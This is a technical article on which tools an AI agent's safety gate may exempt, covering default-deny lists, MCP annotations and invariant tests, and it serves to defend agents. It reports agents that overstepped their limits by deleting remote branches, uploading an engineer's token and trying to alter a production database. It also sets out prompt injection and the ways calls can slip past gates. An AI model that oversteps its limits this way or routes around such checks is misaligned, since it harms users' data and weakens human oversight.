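# Exempting tools from an AI agent's safety gate: default-deny lists, invariant tests and later checks

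## Tool calls, safety gates and the reasons for exemptions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, which are functions that read a file, run a command, query a database or send an e-mail. The model only produces text, which can include tool calls, or requests to run a named tool with given arguments. An ordinary program called the tool loop receives these calls, checks them, runs them and returns the results. Many developers add a safety gate, a check that can block a call or hold it for someone's approval before it runs, and many then let certain tools skip it. Deciding which tools can skip the gate, and what still protects the user when they do, is a software engineering problem that can draw on fifty years of work in computer security.

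### One turn of the tool loop

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

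Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how such an episode works. The program sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, with the form of input each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case a command that lists remote branches. The command has not run yet, because "the model never runs anything on its own". The program's tool loop extracts the arguments, runs the command and sends the result back to the model with the earlier messages. The model then requests the deletion, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. GitHub's Copilot documentation describes the same division of labour, in which the command-line program executes the tools and the model determines when to stop.

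The gate acts after the loop receives a tool request and before it runs the tool. At that point the proposed action is fully specified, including its arguments, but has had no effect. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the Agent SDK, developers can attach functions called hooks at this point to intercept, modify or block a call. A gate could have held the deletion until the user said which branches they meant.

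What the gate covers depends on how the loop runs tools. One reply from the model may contain several tool calls, and each needs its own decision. Anthropic's web search, web fetch and code execution tools run on its own servers and usually finish before the developer's program receives anything. A gate in the developer's loop never handles those calls, so they are exempt in practice whether or not they are on an exemption list. Ready-made loops run each tool as soon as the model calls it, so Anthropic tells developers who need human approval or conditional execution to write the loop by hand.

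A gate can also break, for example when its classifier times out, a configuration file is missing, or the person who should approve has gone home. A gate fails closed if it then keeps the restriction in force, and fails open if it drops it. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause rather than proceed when the approver does not answer. Failing closed can leave an unattended agent idle all night over a harmless command, which is one reason exemptions are appealing.

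### What the gate is for

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, as when it takes a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: instructions that someone has planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
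- Misalignment: the model pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic's internal incident log includes other cases of overeagerness besides the deleted branches. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic tuned its classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing. It wrote at the time that it did not see misaligned models in practice, though it tests each release for misalignment.

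Blocking the action is the remedy in all four cases, so a gate does not need to establish why the agent proposed it. The cause matters more when deciding which tools to exempt. An honest mistake in reading a file usually only wastes a call. Prompt injection is different because planted instructions reach the model through tool output, so even a file read that changes nothing can bring them in. A gate that runs before execution cannot examine text the tool has not yet returned, which is why Anthropic screens tool results with a separate probe. The probe can still screen the results of tools that are exempt from the gate.

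### Why designers exempt tools

A fixed rule adds almost no delay, but a gate that consults a second language model has to wait for that model at every decision. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which applies a rule-based check to every tool call, argues that this delay confines model-based checks to turns of conversation. Claude Code is a partial counterexample. It runs a model-based classifier on tool calls, but only after faster rules have let most of them through, and Anthropic says that routine edits to project files avoid the classifier's latency.

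Checking an agent's actions takes people's attention. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and says constant prompting leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage alone does not establish fatigue, because a careful reader would also accept most prompts if most proposed actions were harmless. Anthropic gives neither the number of prompts behind the figure nor the share of accepted calls that a careful reader would have refused. Repeated approval may also reflect habit or delivery pressure as easily as trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions.

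Figures from OpenAI suggest that few approval prompts involve an action that should be refused. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's coding agent, in internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can reach. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. A reviewing model refused seven of them. If that model was roughly right, a person would have had to approve about a hundred harmless requests for every one that deserved a refusal, which would do little to encourage vigilance.

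Users' behavior is better evidence that prompts wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports concerning agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports fall into both groups). These reports cannot show how common either problem is among users in general. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about Anthropic's usage data, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience.

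Trębacz and colleagues treat this friction as a security problem. Frustrated users switch to a mode in which the environment enforces no rules, or approve commands they do not understand. Others write rules that are far too broad. For example, a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule is also an exemption, and probably a much wider one than a designer would write. A short exemption list that removes the most frequent prompts for harmless actions might keep users from doing these things, though Trębacz and colleagues did not test this.

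File reads are the tools most often exempted from confirmation. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a Brazilian software company built for its own developers. In its approval mode, a person must confirm every file edit and shell command, but reads go ahead without confirmation. The team exempted reads because they carry no risk of modifying the environment and because confirming each one would add "prohibitive friction". The friction is hard to dispute. Reads do leave the environment unchanged, but that doesn't address what the file contains or where its contents might go next. Pinto and colleagues also found that restrictions have to be consistent across tools with overlapping capabilities, so a designer cannot decide whether to exempt a tool by looking at that tool alone.

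For a few tools, a check is circular. If the gate works by asking the user for approval, a tool that only asks the user questions would trigger a question about whether to ask one. Asking for approval to update the agent's own to-do list is nearly as pointless, and Anthropic's fixed list of exempt tools includes the to-do list tool.

### Available, exempt and approved

Discussions of agent permissions often confuse a tool's availability, its exemption from a gate, and the approval of a call to it. A tool is available if the model can request it. It is exempt from a gate if calls to it skip that check. Approval applies to a single call with its arguments, and the program grants it only after the call passes every applicable check.

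Product terms can blur the difference between making a tool available and approving its use in advance. The `allowed_tools` setting in Anthropic's Agent SDK pre-approves the tools it lists, but despite its name, unlisted tools remain available to the model. To hide a built-in tool, the developer has to list it in `disallowed_tools`. Qoder's *Permission Control*, the documentation of another agent toolkit, separates availability from approval more clearly. The developer first determines which tools the model may use in a session, and then the conditions under which those tools may execute.

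A call in Anthropic's toolkit can pass through six steps: hooks, deny rules, rules that require asking the user, the current permission mode, allow rules, and a function called `canUseTool`, where developers can write their own check. Each step can settle the call or pass it on. Pre-approval takes effect at the fifth step, so a call it approves never reaches the developer's function at the sixth. Anthropic warns that checks placed there are "silently bypassed" for such a tool. One version of the toolkit prints a warning when a developer's settings have this effect, which suggests that developers often misunderstand it.

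The earlier steps still apply, however. An agent might have a file-reading tool on the pre-approval list and a shell tool that is not on it. If a deny rule covers a folder of secrets, a request to read that folder fails at the second step, even though the file-reading tool is available and exempt from the developer's check. If a shell command goes to the user and the user approves it, the command runs even though the shell tool has no exemption. An engineer who knows that a tool is exempt therefore knows which check a call will skip, but has to follow the remaining steps to learn whether the call will run.

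### Two principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information, two of which are directly relevant to exemptions.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system denies access unless conditions specified by the designer are met. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They add that the designers of a large system will always give some objects too little thought, so the default has to be safe for those objects. *SoK* (2024), a review of work on safe and secure defaults, traces that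 whole tradition back to this principle.

Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that sends agents' tool calls through a single gateway. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths were mediated, but a later count on the running system found 59 paths from agent to system, 43 of them mediated. The author withdrew the original claim and now claims complete mediation only for tool calls and for the functions that the system offers to agents.

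Looking up a tool's name on an exemption list is arguably a check made on every call, but it doesn't examine the call's arguments. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers access to objects, and with most tools the arguments identify the object, such as the file to read or the address to contact. The lookup also resembles remembering the result of an earlier authority check to save time. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted such proposals "examined skeptically", because a remembered result becomes outdated when authority changes. An exemption applies the designer's original judgement of a tool to every later call, though the tool's code may have changed since.

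Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not prohibitions. Where a design violates one, they asked for a careful review to make sure that the designer has accounted for the trouble or that it is unimportant. Another of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, even supports exemptions, because it calls for protection that people can apply correctly as a matter of routine, and a prompt that users accept without reading hardly qualifies. But an exemption breaks complete mediation unless another check examines the call, including its arguments. That check may come before the gate, as a deny rule does in Anthropic's toolkit, or after it, and a designer who adds a tool to the list needs to know which check it is.

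## How a default-deny exemption list decides

An exemption list needs an exact rule because much of its value lies in how it handles tools that nobody thought about. Let the registry R be the set of tools that the tool loop can run, and let the exemption list E be a subset of R. When the model requests a tool by name, the loop looks the name up in R and gets a tool t. The call skips the gate only if t is in E.

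```
handle(call):
    t = resolve(call.name, R)        # exact match, or nothing
    if t is nothing:
        return "unknown tool"

    exempt = false
    try:
        exempt = (t.id is in E)
    on any error:
        exempt = false

    if not exempt and gate(t, call.arguments) does not pass:
        return "refused"

    if later_checks(t, call.arguments) pass:
        run t with call.arguments
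```

The value `exempt` starts as false, and only a successful lookup can make it true.

Under default deny, an unlisted tool is not exempt from the gate, but it still runs if the gate passes the call. Some designs instead use the list to decide whether a call can run at all. go-steer's *Permissions*, the documentation for the open-source agent core-agent, describes both arrangements. In the default mode, `ask`, an unlisted call prompts the user. In `allow` mode, the program rejects the call, which suits unattended runs where nobody could answer a prompt. If someone forgets to list a harmless tool, the user gets an unnecessary prompt in `ask` mode, while the agent can't use the tool at all in `allow` mode.

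### Eight tools and a ninth

Suppose an agent has eight tools and the exemption list E contains `read_file`, `search_text` and `record_plan`. The first two are local reads. `fetch_url` is an external read, so its request leaves the system and can carry data with it. `spawn_agent` starts a second agent that can call its own tools, so it can have any effect those tools allow.

The alternative design keeps a list of gated tools, G, and lets every other tool through. If G contains the other five tools, the two designs treat all eight tools the same way. Suppose a developer then adds `delete_branch` to the registry and edits neither list.

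| Tool | What a call does | With a list of exempt tools (E) | With a list of gated tools (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | reads a local file | skips the gate | skips the gate |
| `search_text` | searches local files | skips the gate | skips the gate |
| `record_plan` | saves the agent's plan | skips the gate | skips the gate |
| `fetch_url` | requests a web address | gate applies | gate applies |
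| `write_file` | changes a file | gate applies | gate applies |
| `run_shell` | runs any command | gate applies | gate applies |
| `send_email` | sends a message | gate applies | gate applies |
| `spawn_agent` | starts another agent | gate applies | gate applies |
| `delete_branch` (new) | deletes a line of work | gate applies | skips the gate |

The two designs give the same result as long as every tool in R is on exactly one of the two lists. A new tool is on neither, so the default applies. With E, the developer sees an approval prompt the first time the agent tries to delete a branch, and can decide whether the tool belongs in E. With G, the deletion runs without a prompt, and nobody has a reason to look at the list until the agent deletes the wrong branch. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applied to a list of tools.

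Default deny does not catch a wrong entry. If someone adds `delete_branch` to E, the rule exempts it, and catching the mistake requires a separate test of the list. mast's *permissions* (2026), the documentation of a program that reuses core-agent's gate, records such a mistake. Both projects once exempted `fetch_url` from one of their checks and later removed the exemption because the tool sends requests over the network.

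### Testing the tool that will run

The pseudocode checks the tool that `resolve` returned and then runs that same tool. If a program checked the name as the model wrote it and resolved it only afterwards, it could check one tool and run another.

A tool's name may not identify it uniquely. Many agents get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which programs called servers offer tools to an agent. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls for names to be unique only within one server, so an agent connected to two servers may find a tool called `search` on each. If a developer reviews the first and puts the bare name `search` on the list, the second becomes exempt too. The specification recommends adding a prefix that identifies the server, but warns against using the name a server reports for itself, since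 two servers may report the same one. An entry in E should therefore combine an identifier the developer assigned to the server with the tool's exact name, including capitalization.

Aliases cause no trouble if the loop resolves names before checking the exemption list. If `open_file` is a second name for `read_file`, both resolve to the same tool and the same entry. A renamed tool loses its exemption until someone updates the list, which is inconvenient but correct, because a new name may come with new behavior. If a name matches nothing in R, the loop should return an error rather than guess the nearest match.

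*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) gives pseudocode that resolves the requested action to a tool, then authorizes that tool, then denies the call if a certificate tied to the user's intent is missing, invalid or expired. As printed, however, the pseudocode passes the original input to the next stage instead of the resolved tool, so its protection depends on that stage resolving that input to the same tool.

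File paths raise the same problem. go-steer's older documentation describes a check that does not follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The operating system does follow them, so the check could assess one file while the file tool opened another. mast now finds the file's real location before comparing it with the permitted folders, and treats the path as out of bounds if this fails for any reason other than the file not existing yet.

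MCP also lets a server change its set of tools. A developer could store a fingerprint of each exempt tool's description and input format, and withdraw the exemption when either changes. This would catch changes the server declares, but not an undeclared change to code running on someone else's machine.

### Wildcards, bad settings and failed lookups

Within one server, a wildcard entry such as "every tool from this server" has the same weakness as the gated list, because it exempts any tool the supplier adds later. Anthropic limits the damage by accepting tool-name wildcards in allow rules only after a literal server prefix, so a single entry cannot cover several servers. A stricter designer would expand the wildcard into individual tool names during review, which leaves later additions unlisted. Approvals that users give during a session need the same care. One function in mast stores "allow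 every call to this tool" under the whole group of MCP tools, and the documentation now directs developers to another function that stores it only for the tool named in the prompt.

When a configuration file contains a mistake, a program can either fall back to a cautious value or refuse to start. tomo's *policy* (2026) documents another agent's permission code, which has the settings allow, ask and deny, and turns any unknown or empty value into ask "so a typo fails closed". That is true of a mistyped "allow", but a mistyped "deny" also becomes "ask", which is looser than the user intended. mast avoids this problem by reporting an error at startup when a pattern is malformed or a rule bundle's name is unknown.

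If the whole list is unreadable, the program can treat E as empty and gate every tool. If one lookup raises an exception, the gate applies to that call. Neither rule helps if the gate lets a call through without the user's approval when it cannot ask the user, as published tools often do. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of MCP servers that ask the user before a destructive action. The server cannot reach the user directly, so the host, the application in which the agent runs, has to relay the question. Of 168 tools that ask by default, 38 refuse to act if the host cannot relay the question, 30 go ahead anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself. The 168 tools come from only 19 code repositories, so the proportions reflect the habits of a few developers.

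### The tool that satisfies the gate

`record_plan` is on E for a different reason from the two reads. If the gate refused every call until the agent had recorded a plan, and `record_plan` were not exempt, the agent would need a plan in order to record one, and no gated call could ever pass. Gating a tool that asks the user questions, by contrast, would only be redundant. mast has an optional gate of this kind and documents the exemption for `record_plan` as an "escape valve".

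Necessity is a weaker ground for an exemption than harmlessness, because `record_plan` still changes something when it saves a plan. The tool should therefore do as little as possible, such as writing one document to a fixed place. If it took a file path as an argument, it would amount to an ungated `write_file`. The circularity also justifies exempting only `record_plan`. mast sensibly exempts reads from its plan requirement so that the agent can do research before it plans, but the gate would still work without that exemption.

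Treating an unreadable list as an empty E causes a problem in the circular case, because the gate then covers `record_plan` too and the agent can never satisfy it. A program with a gate like this should either stop at startup and report the error, or keep the `record_plan` exemption in its code and load only the rest from a file.

### Exempting commands instead of tools

`run_shell` cannot go on E, because an exemption by name covers every call, and what a call does depends almost entirely on its arguments. One call can list a folder and the next can delete it. The effects of a tool that runs database queries also depend on its arguments, as do those of `spawn_agent`, whose argument is a task for another model.

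A narrower exemption has to depend on those arguments. Permission rules in Claude Code take the form `Tool` or `Tool(specifier)`, and `Bash(*)` and plain `Bash` both match every command. In go-steer, `bash:git status` matches exactly that command, and `bash:git *` matches any command that begins with "git". Under rules like these, E contains pairs of a tool and a pattern, and a call skips the gate only if it matches both the tool and the pattern in one pair. A command that matches no pattern goes to the gate, so default deny now protects against unforeseen commands as well as unforeseen tools.

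mast's documentation lists three ready-made bundles of such rules. The `read_only` bundle, which is on by default, covers commands for looking around, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. The operator has to switch on the other two. `dev_tools` adds inspection commands for programmers, such as `git status`, and `core_agent_tools` covers core-agent's own tools for reading and searching files. A rule that ends in a wildcard exempts only a single, simple command with every argument written out literally, and anything more complicated goes back to the normal prompt. The `find` command gets an extra restriction because it can delete files and start other programs as well as search. Arguments that invoke those abilities cancel the exemption.

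The developers left out `awk` and `sed`, two standard commands for processing text, because each takes a small program as its argument, and inspecting the command's options cannot establish what that program will do. The documentation states the principle: "Verbs whose payload is code don't get prefix entries." This applies the argument for keeping `run_shell` off E to individual commands.

The bundles still depend on a judgement about what is harmless. `read_only` includes `env`, which doesn't change anything but does print the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The documentation is evidence of careful design more than of protection in use, because mast has no shell tool and never runs the code that applies these rules.

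core-agent also has a built-in list of forbidden commands. mast's documentation of the same mechanism warns developers not to mistake it for a security boundary, since a short list of patterns cannot cover everything a shell can express. That is the weakness of the gated list again, on a much larger scale, because a registry might contain fifty tools while the number of possible commands has no limit.

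Rules on commands also tend to widen with use. core-agent can suggest permanent rules based on a session's approvals. When a user has approved several commands that start with the same word, it suggests a rule for everything that starts with that word. A user who approved `git status` and `git log` would get the suggestion `bash:git *`, which also covers deleting a branch. The program sorts narrower suggestions first, but a person still has to notice that the broader rule covers more than the commands already approved.

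### Tools that declare themselves read-only

Maintaining E by hand is tedious, and MCP seems to offer an alternative. A server can annotate a tool with `readOnlyHint`, which declares that the tool does not modify its environment. A program could exempt every tool with that annotation instead of keeping a list.

The specification's July 2026 revision says that clients, the programs that connect to servers, "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for its .NET software kit, adds that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on an untrusted server's annotations. The project's blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that the hint informs one decision, whether to skip a confirmation, and that skipping it makes sense only if the hint is true. It argues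 that if safety depends on a statement being true, the guarantee should come from a mechanism that enforces it, such as an authorization layer.

A company that runs its own servers has better grounds for trust, and the post accepts that a client might automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server. But it notes that most clients treat installing a server as sufficient trust, which is a low bar for an exemption.

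An accurate read-only annotation doesn't show that a tool is safe to exempt. The developer of `fetch_url` could correctly call it read-only because it modifies nothing, but it still sends a request outside the system. MCP has a separate hint, `openWorldHint`, for tools that deal with outside parties. A program that checked only `readOnlyHint` would exempt every tool annotated as both read-only and open-world. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on publicly reachable MCP servers and found that this was the most common combination, used on 39.9% of them. Most of these came from a single publisher's template, and without that publisher the share falls to 7.3%.

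Many tools have no annotations. Trofimov and Novikov found none on 26.0% of tools, or 47.2% excluding the same publisher. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Under MCP's defaults, a tool without annotations counts as able to modify things, possibly destructive and open-world, so a program that follows those defaults gates it.

Some agents apply the same idea to their own code. jess' *gate* (2026) documents a gate that allows any tool whose code includes a marker called `Safe` and, when no approver is present, refuses all others. The agent's developers presumably control both the tools and the gate, so trust is less of a problem. But review is harder, because a programmer can add a tool and exempt it in the same file without changing a central list. tomo distinguishes its own tools from outside ones, which need approval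 even if their type would normally run freely, unless the user has written a rule for that exact tool.

Annotations are safer when they can add checks but not remove them. For example, a program might exempt a tool only if it is in E and has no destructive annotation. Wrongly annotating a tool as destructive then leads to an unnecessary check, but wrongly annotating it as safe has no effect.

### What each kind of error costs

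Default deny may slow the adoption of new tools, since each one triggers the gate until somebody reviews it. Yao and colleagues' figures give an idea of the tradeoff. They paired a sample of destructive MCP tools with 25 popular open-source applications and found that in 60.7% of pairs the model could act without approval by default. If every application prompted for any tool without an annotation marking it read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

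These percentages count pairs of tools and applications, not calls, so they do not predict how many prompts a user would see. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools wrongly annotated as safe. A manually maintained list would gate those too, unless someone listed them by mistake, but it would also prompt for correctly annotated harmless tools until someone reviewed them.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a new tool is dangerous, q the chance that a given call to a dangerous tool is one the gate would rightly stop, L the loss if that call runs, and c the cost of one unnecessary check. For each call to an unreviewed tool, default deny wastes (1 − p)c on average, while a list of gated tools loses pqL. Default deny is cheaper when

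L / c > (1 − p) / (pq).

If p is one half and q is one in a hundred, roughly the share of approval requests that OpenAI's reviewing model refused, the right-hand side is 100. If a check takes ten seconds of someone's time, default deny is then worthwhile once a bad call does harm equivalent to more than about 17 minutes of work. With p at one in ten, the threshold rises to two and a half hours. Deleting a colleague's unsaved work or e-mailing a customer list to the wrong person could easily exceed either threshold, but a misplaced calendar entry would not.

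The value of p has probably risen. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published MCP tools. In that analysis, tools that directly modify external environments grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. These figures measure usage, not the share of newly added tools, but the trend makes it harder to assume that an unfamiliar tool only looks things up.

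The calculation leaves out approval fatigue, which strengthens the objection. If a popular harmless tool waits weeks for review, the gate could prompt users so often that they switch it off. The remedy is to review new tools quickly, since exempting one takes a single line.

Refusing unlisted calls outright would be far more disruptive. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of making destructive tools refuse to act whenever the host could not relay their question to the user. No destructive call would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the tool-application pairs would end in a refusal. Across the wider set of 41 applications and developer kits, 14.4% of all pairs would end in a refusal even though the user had already approved the call in the host, because the server cannot detect that approval.

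## Testing that every exempt tool is in the guarded class

Adding `run_shell` to the exemption list E takes one line, which a reviewer may approve along with forty others. Default deny cannot catch that line, but an invariant test can, because it runs on every code change and checks that every tool in E has a given property.

### Two properties of an exemption list

The test needs something to compare E with. One candidate is the guarded class, the tools whose every call a later check still judges. (From here on, G stands for this class and no longer for the list of gated tools in the eight-tool example.) The other is the dangerous class D, the tools that can run code, change or destroy state that matters, or send data out. This gives two properties to test:

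- Inclusion, E ⊆ G: every exempt tool is guarded.
- Disjointness, E ∩ D = ∅: no exempt tool is dangerous.

Neither inclusion nor disjointness implies the other. Suppose every shell command is checked against a rule after the gate. Then `run_shell` is in G, but it is also in D because it can still run any code the rule allows. A list containing only `run_shell` therefore satisfies inclusion but violates disjointness. A tool that reports the time of day is harmless, and its calls probably aren't checked after the gate. If they aren't, a list containing only that tool satisfies disjointness but violates inclusion.

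If the developer defines G to exclude every dangerous tool, one inclusion test can replace the separate inclusion and disjointness tests, because a list inside G cannot overlap D. But membership in G then depends on two facts, and a failing test does not show which one is missing. Dropping the disjointness test without redefining G is riskier, because only the later check then stands between the model and the shell, and nothing else would catch a mistake in that check.

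Apache Magpie, an open-source project with tools for checking coding agents' settings, uses the disjointness form. Its lint program reads the permission file of an agent called OpenCode and checks that no rule automatically approves a command from a list of dangerous families, which includes `git push`, `sudo` and `ssh`. OpenCode applies the last rule that matches, so the lint program works out which rule would decide a command instead of judging each rule alone. A companion audit also reports files that approve every shell command or every tool. Both programs depend on a list of known dangers, so they miss any dangerous command that isn't on it.

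### Three edits to the eight-tool list

The Python test below gives each of the eight tools one label and derives both classes from the labels. `EXEMPT` is the program's exemption list, which starts with `read_file`, `search_text` and `record_plan`. The example assumes that three rules run after the gate. One checks the path in every file read or write, another checks every shell command, and the third checks that a plan goes to its fixed place. No later check covers web requests, e-mails or new agents.

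```python
KIND = {
    "read_file":   "local read",
    "search_text": "local read",
    "record_plan": "plan",
    "fetch_url":   "external read",
    "write_file":  "write",
    "run_shell":   "run code",
    "send_email":  "send",
    "spawn_agent": "start agent",
}
GUARDED   = {"local read", "plan", "write", "run code"}
DANGEROUS = {"external read", "write", "run code", "send", "start agent"}

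def outside_guarded(tools):
    return {t for t in tools if KIND.get(t) not in GUARDED}

def in_dangerous(tools):
    return {t for t in tools if KIND.get(t) in DANGEROUS}

def test_inclusion():
    assert outside_guarded(EXEMPT) == set()

def test_disjointness():
    assert in_dangerous(EXEMPT) == set()
```

Both tests pass on the original list. Now suppose a developer makes one of three edits.

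| Edit | Inclusion | Disjointness |
|---|---|---|
| exempt `run_shell` | passes | fails |
| exempt `delete_branch`, a new tool with no label | fails | passes |
| exempt `fetch_url`, mislabelled "local read" | passes | passes |

Exempting `run_shell` fails only the disjointness check. It would also have failed the inclusion check if the developer had left "write" and "run code" out of `GUARDED`.

`delete_branch` has no label, so the lookup returns nothing. The disjointness test passes because the tool isn't labeled dangerous, but the inclusion test fails because it isn't labeled guarded either. Inclusion therefore fails closed when information is missing, while disjointness fails open, so inclusion is the better choice for a project that wants only one of the two tests.

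A developer can also make a disjointness test fail closed by treating every unlabelled tool as dangerous. Netresearch's *ADR-094*, a design record for the nr-llm extension to the website system TYPO3, labels tools by how sensitive their data is and gives unknown tools the most sensitive label. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies the same default in a scheme that sorts tool calls into five classes by how far they can be undone.

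The third edit is the troubling one because it wrongly labels `fetch_url` as a local read, which counts as guarded. The rule that judges file paths has no path to examine in a web request. With its correct label, the tool would fail both tests. The developers of core-agent and mast once made a similar mistake with the same tool.

### What the test depends on

The labels must be independent of the exemption list. If a program generated `GUARDED` from `EXEMPT`, the test would compare the list with itself and could never fail. In jess, the marker `Safe` is both the label and the exemption, so there is nothing to compare. Netresearch keeps its labels in code rather than configuration so that an administrator cannot relabel a tool to let it through the gate. A project might also require a second person to approve label changes.

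Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of the rules that assign calls to their five classes, and all passed. They acknowledge that the test was circular, because they had derived the expected answers from the same rules. The result shows that the program applies the rules as written, but not whether the rules are right.

The test should also examine the live registry, by calling the same function that builds it for the agent. A list written by hand for the test (a fixture) contains only the tools the programmer remembered. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a classification of reported bugs, includes 19 issues in which a tool existed in the code but did not reach the client in usable form. In 16 of them, the server declared or registered the tool wrongly, for example under a faulty name. Most such faults hide a tool rather than expose one, but they show that the tools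 in the source code can differ from those in the running program.

Two further tests cover the registry and the labels:

```python
def test_names():
    live = {t.id for t in build_registry()}
    assert live == set(KIND)      # every tool has a label, and no label is stale
    assert EXEMPT <= live         # no exemption is stale

def test_can_fail():
    assert in_dangerous({"run_shell"}) == {"run_shell"}
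    assert outside_guarded({"no_such_tool"}) == {"no_such_tool"}
```

With `test_names` in place, adding `delete_branch` to the registry causes a failure before anyone considers exempting it. A stale exemption is harmless while no tool has that name, but a new tool that reuses the name would inherit the exemption without review.

`test_can_fail` gives the two functions entries they must reject. If somebody renames the label "run code" to "execute" in `KIND` but forgets to update `DANGEROUS`, the disjointness check would wrongly accept `run_shell`. Without a deliberately bad entry, the test would keep passing and nobody would notice the error.

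django-moo's *moo.core.tests.test_security_attribute_coverage* documents a published test with most of these parts, though in software for text-based virtual worlds and not in an agent. Users' programs run in a sandbox there, and the server has to check whether they may read each attribute of an object. Programmers declare each method either as one the sandbox checks or as exempt because it does its own check, which is close to the idea of a guarded class. The tests fail if a public attribute has no classification, if the categories overlap, or if a declared name no longer exists. The developers call them a tripwire, because without them a new, unclassified method would silently skip the check.

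Testing a few named examples is weaker than testing every exempt tool. CodeTether, a coding agent, has a fixed list of read-only tools that it may run in parallel. Its documentation illustrates the list with four assertions that `read` and `grep` are on it and `bash` and `write` are not. All four would still hold if someone added `delete_branch` to the list.

### Loops that run without their gate

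None of these tests shows that the running loop consults the gate or the later checks that membership of G depends on. nr-llm's tool loop had such a weakness until July 2026, and Netresearch's *ADR-120* (2026) describes the fix.

The class that runs the loop took three security components as optional arguments: a policy that combined several permission checks, a lookup of the tools a given configuration allowed, and a validator for the arguments of tool calls. If a programmer left one out, the loop enforced less, and neither the tests nor the code-checking tools detected the omission.

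The project's roadmap proposed making all three components required and giving the tests "null" stand-ins, which have the right type but do nothing. While working through the plan, the developers found that it relied on two false assumptions, both of which erred on the unsafe side.

The first concerned the component that looked up allowed tools. In production the loop always had a policy and returned the policy's verdict before reaching any code that used the lookup. The component was therefore dead code, although production was not missing a check because the policy did the same one. Making the component required would have made it look as if it enforced the check.

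The second was more serious. A loop with no policy fell back on older code, which still removed disabled tools, kept administrators' tools from other users and applied the configuration's own limits. If the proposed null policy allowed everything, it would have been less safe than having no policy, because it would have returned the requested tools without any of these protections. A null policy that refused everything would have been safe, but tests that needed to run tools couldn't have used it.

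The developers instead made the policy required, deleted the lookup component along with the older code, and gave the validator a default that is always present. They wrote no null gate, even in the test folders, because "a gate that does not exist cannot be wired by accident." The tests now build the real policy with a short helper function.

The change immediately exposed a gap. Some tests used a configuration that named no model provider. The real policy treats a missing provider as a service that could be anywhere in the world, so it withholds every tool whose data is more sensitive than editorial content. Production had always withheld a tool called `fetch_logs` from such configurations, but no functional test had detected this because none had run the gate. The developers corrected the test configurations and did not change the policy.

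They also added a test of the production wiring. It gets a tool loop from the component that assembles the application and checks that the loop has the full policy, not a narrower one of the same type. A site that installs nr-llm can still substitute its own policy, and a test in Netresearch's package cannot detect that. Netresearch considers this a smaller and more visible risk because somebody has to make the substitution deliberately.

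nr-llm's policy acts earlier than the gate described so far, because it decides which tools the loop offers the model. The lesson carries over to the guarded class all the same. If a later check is an optional argument, a tool is guarded only in those loops to which someone passed the check. A test of G should therefore build the production loop, request an exempt tool with arguments that the later check ought to refuse, and confirm the refusal.

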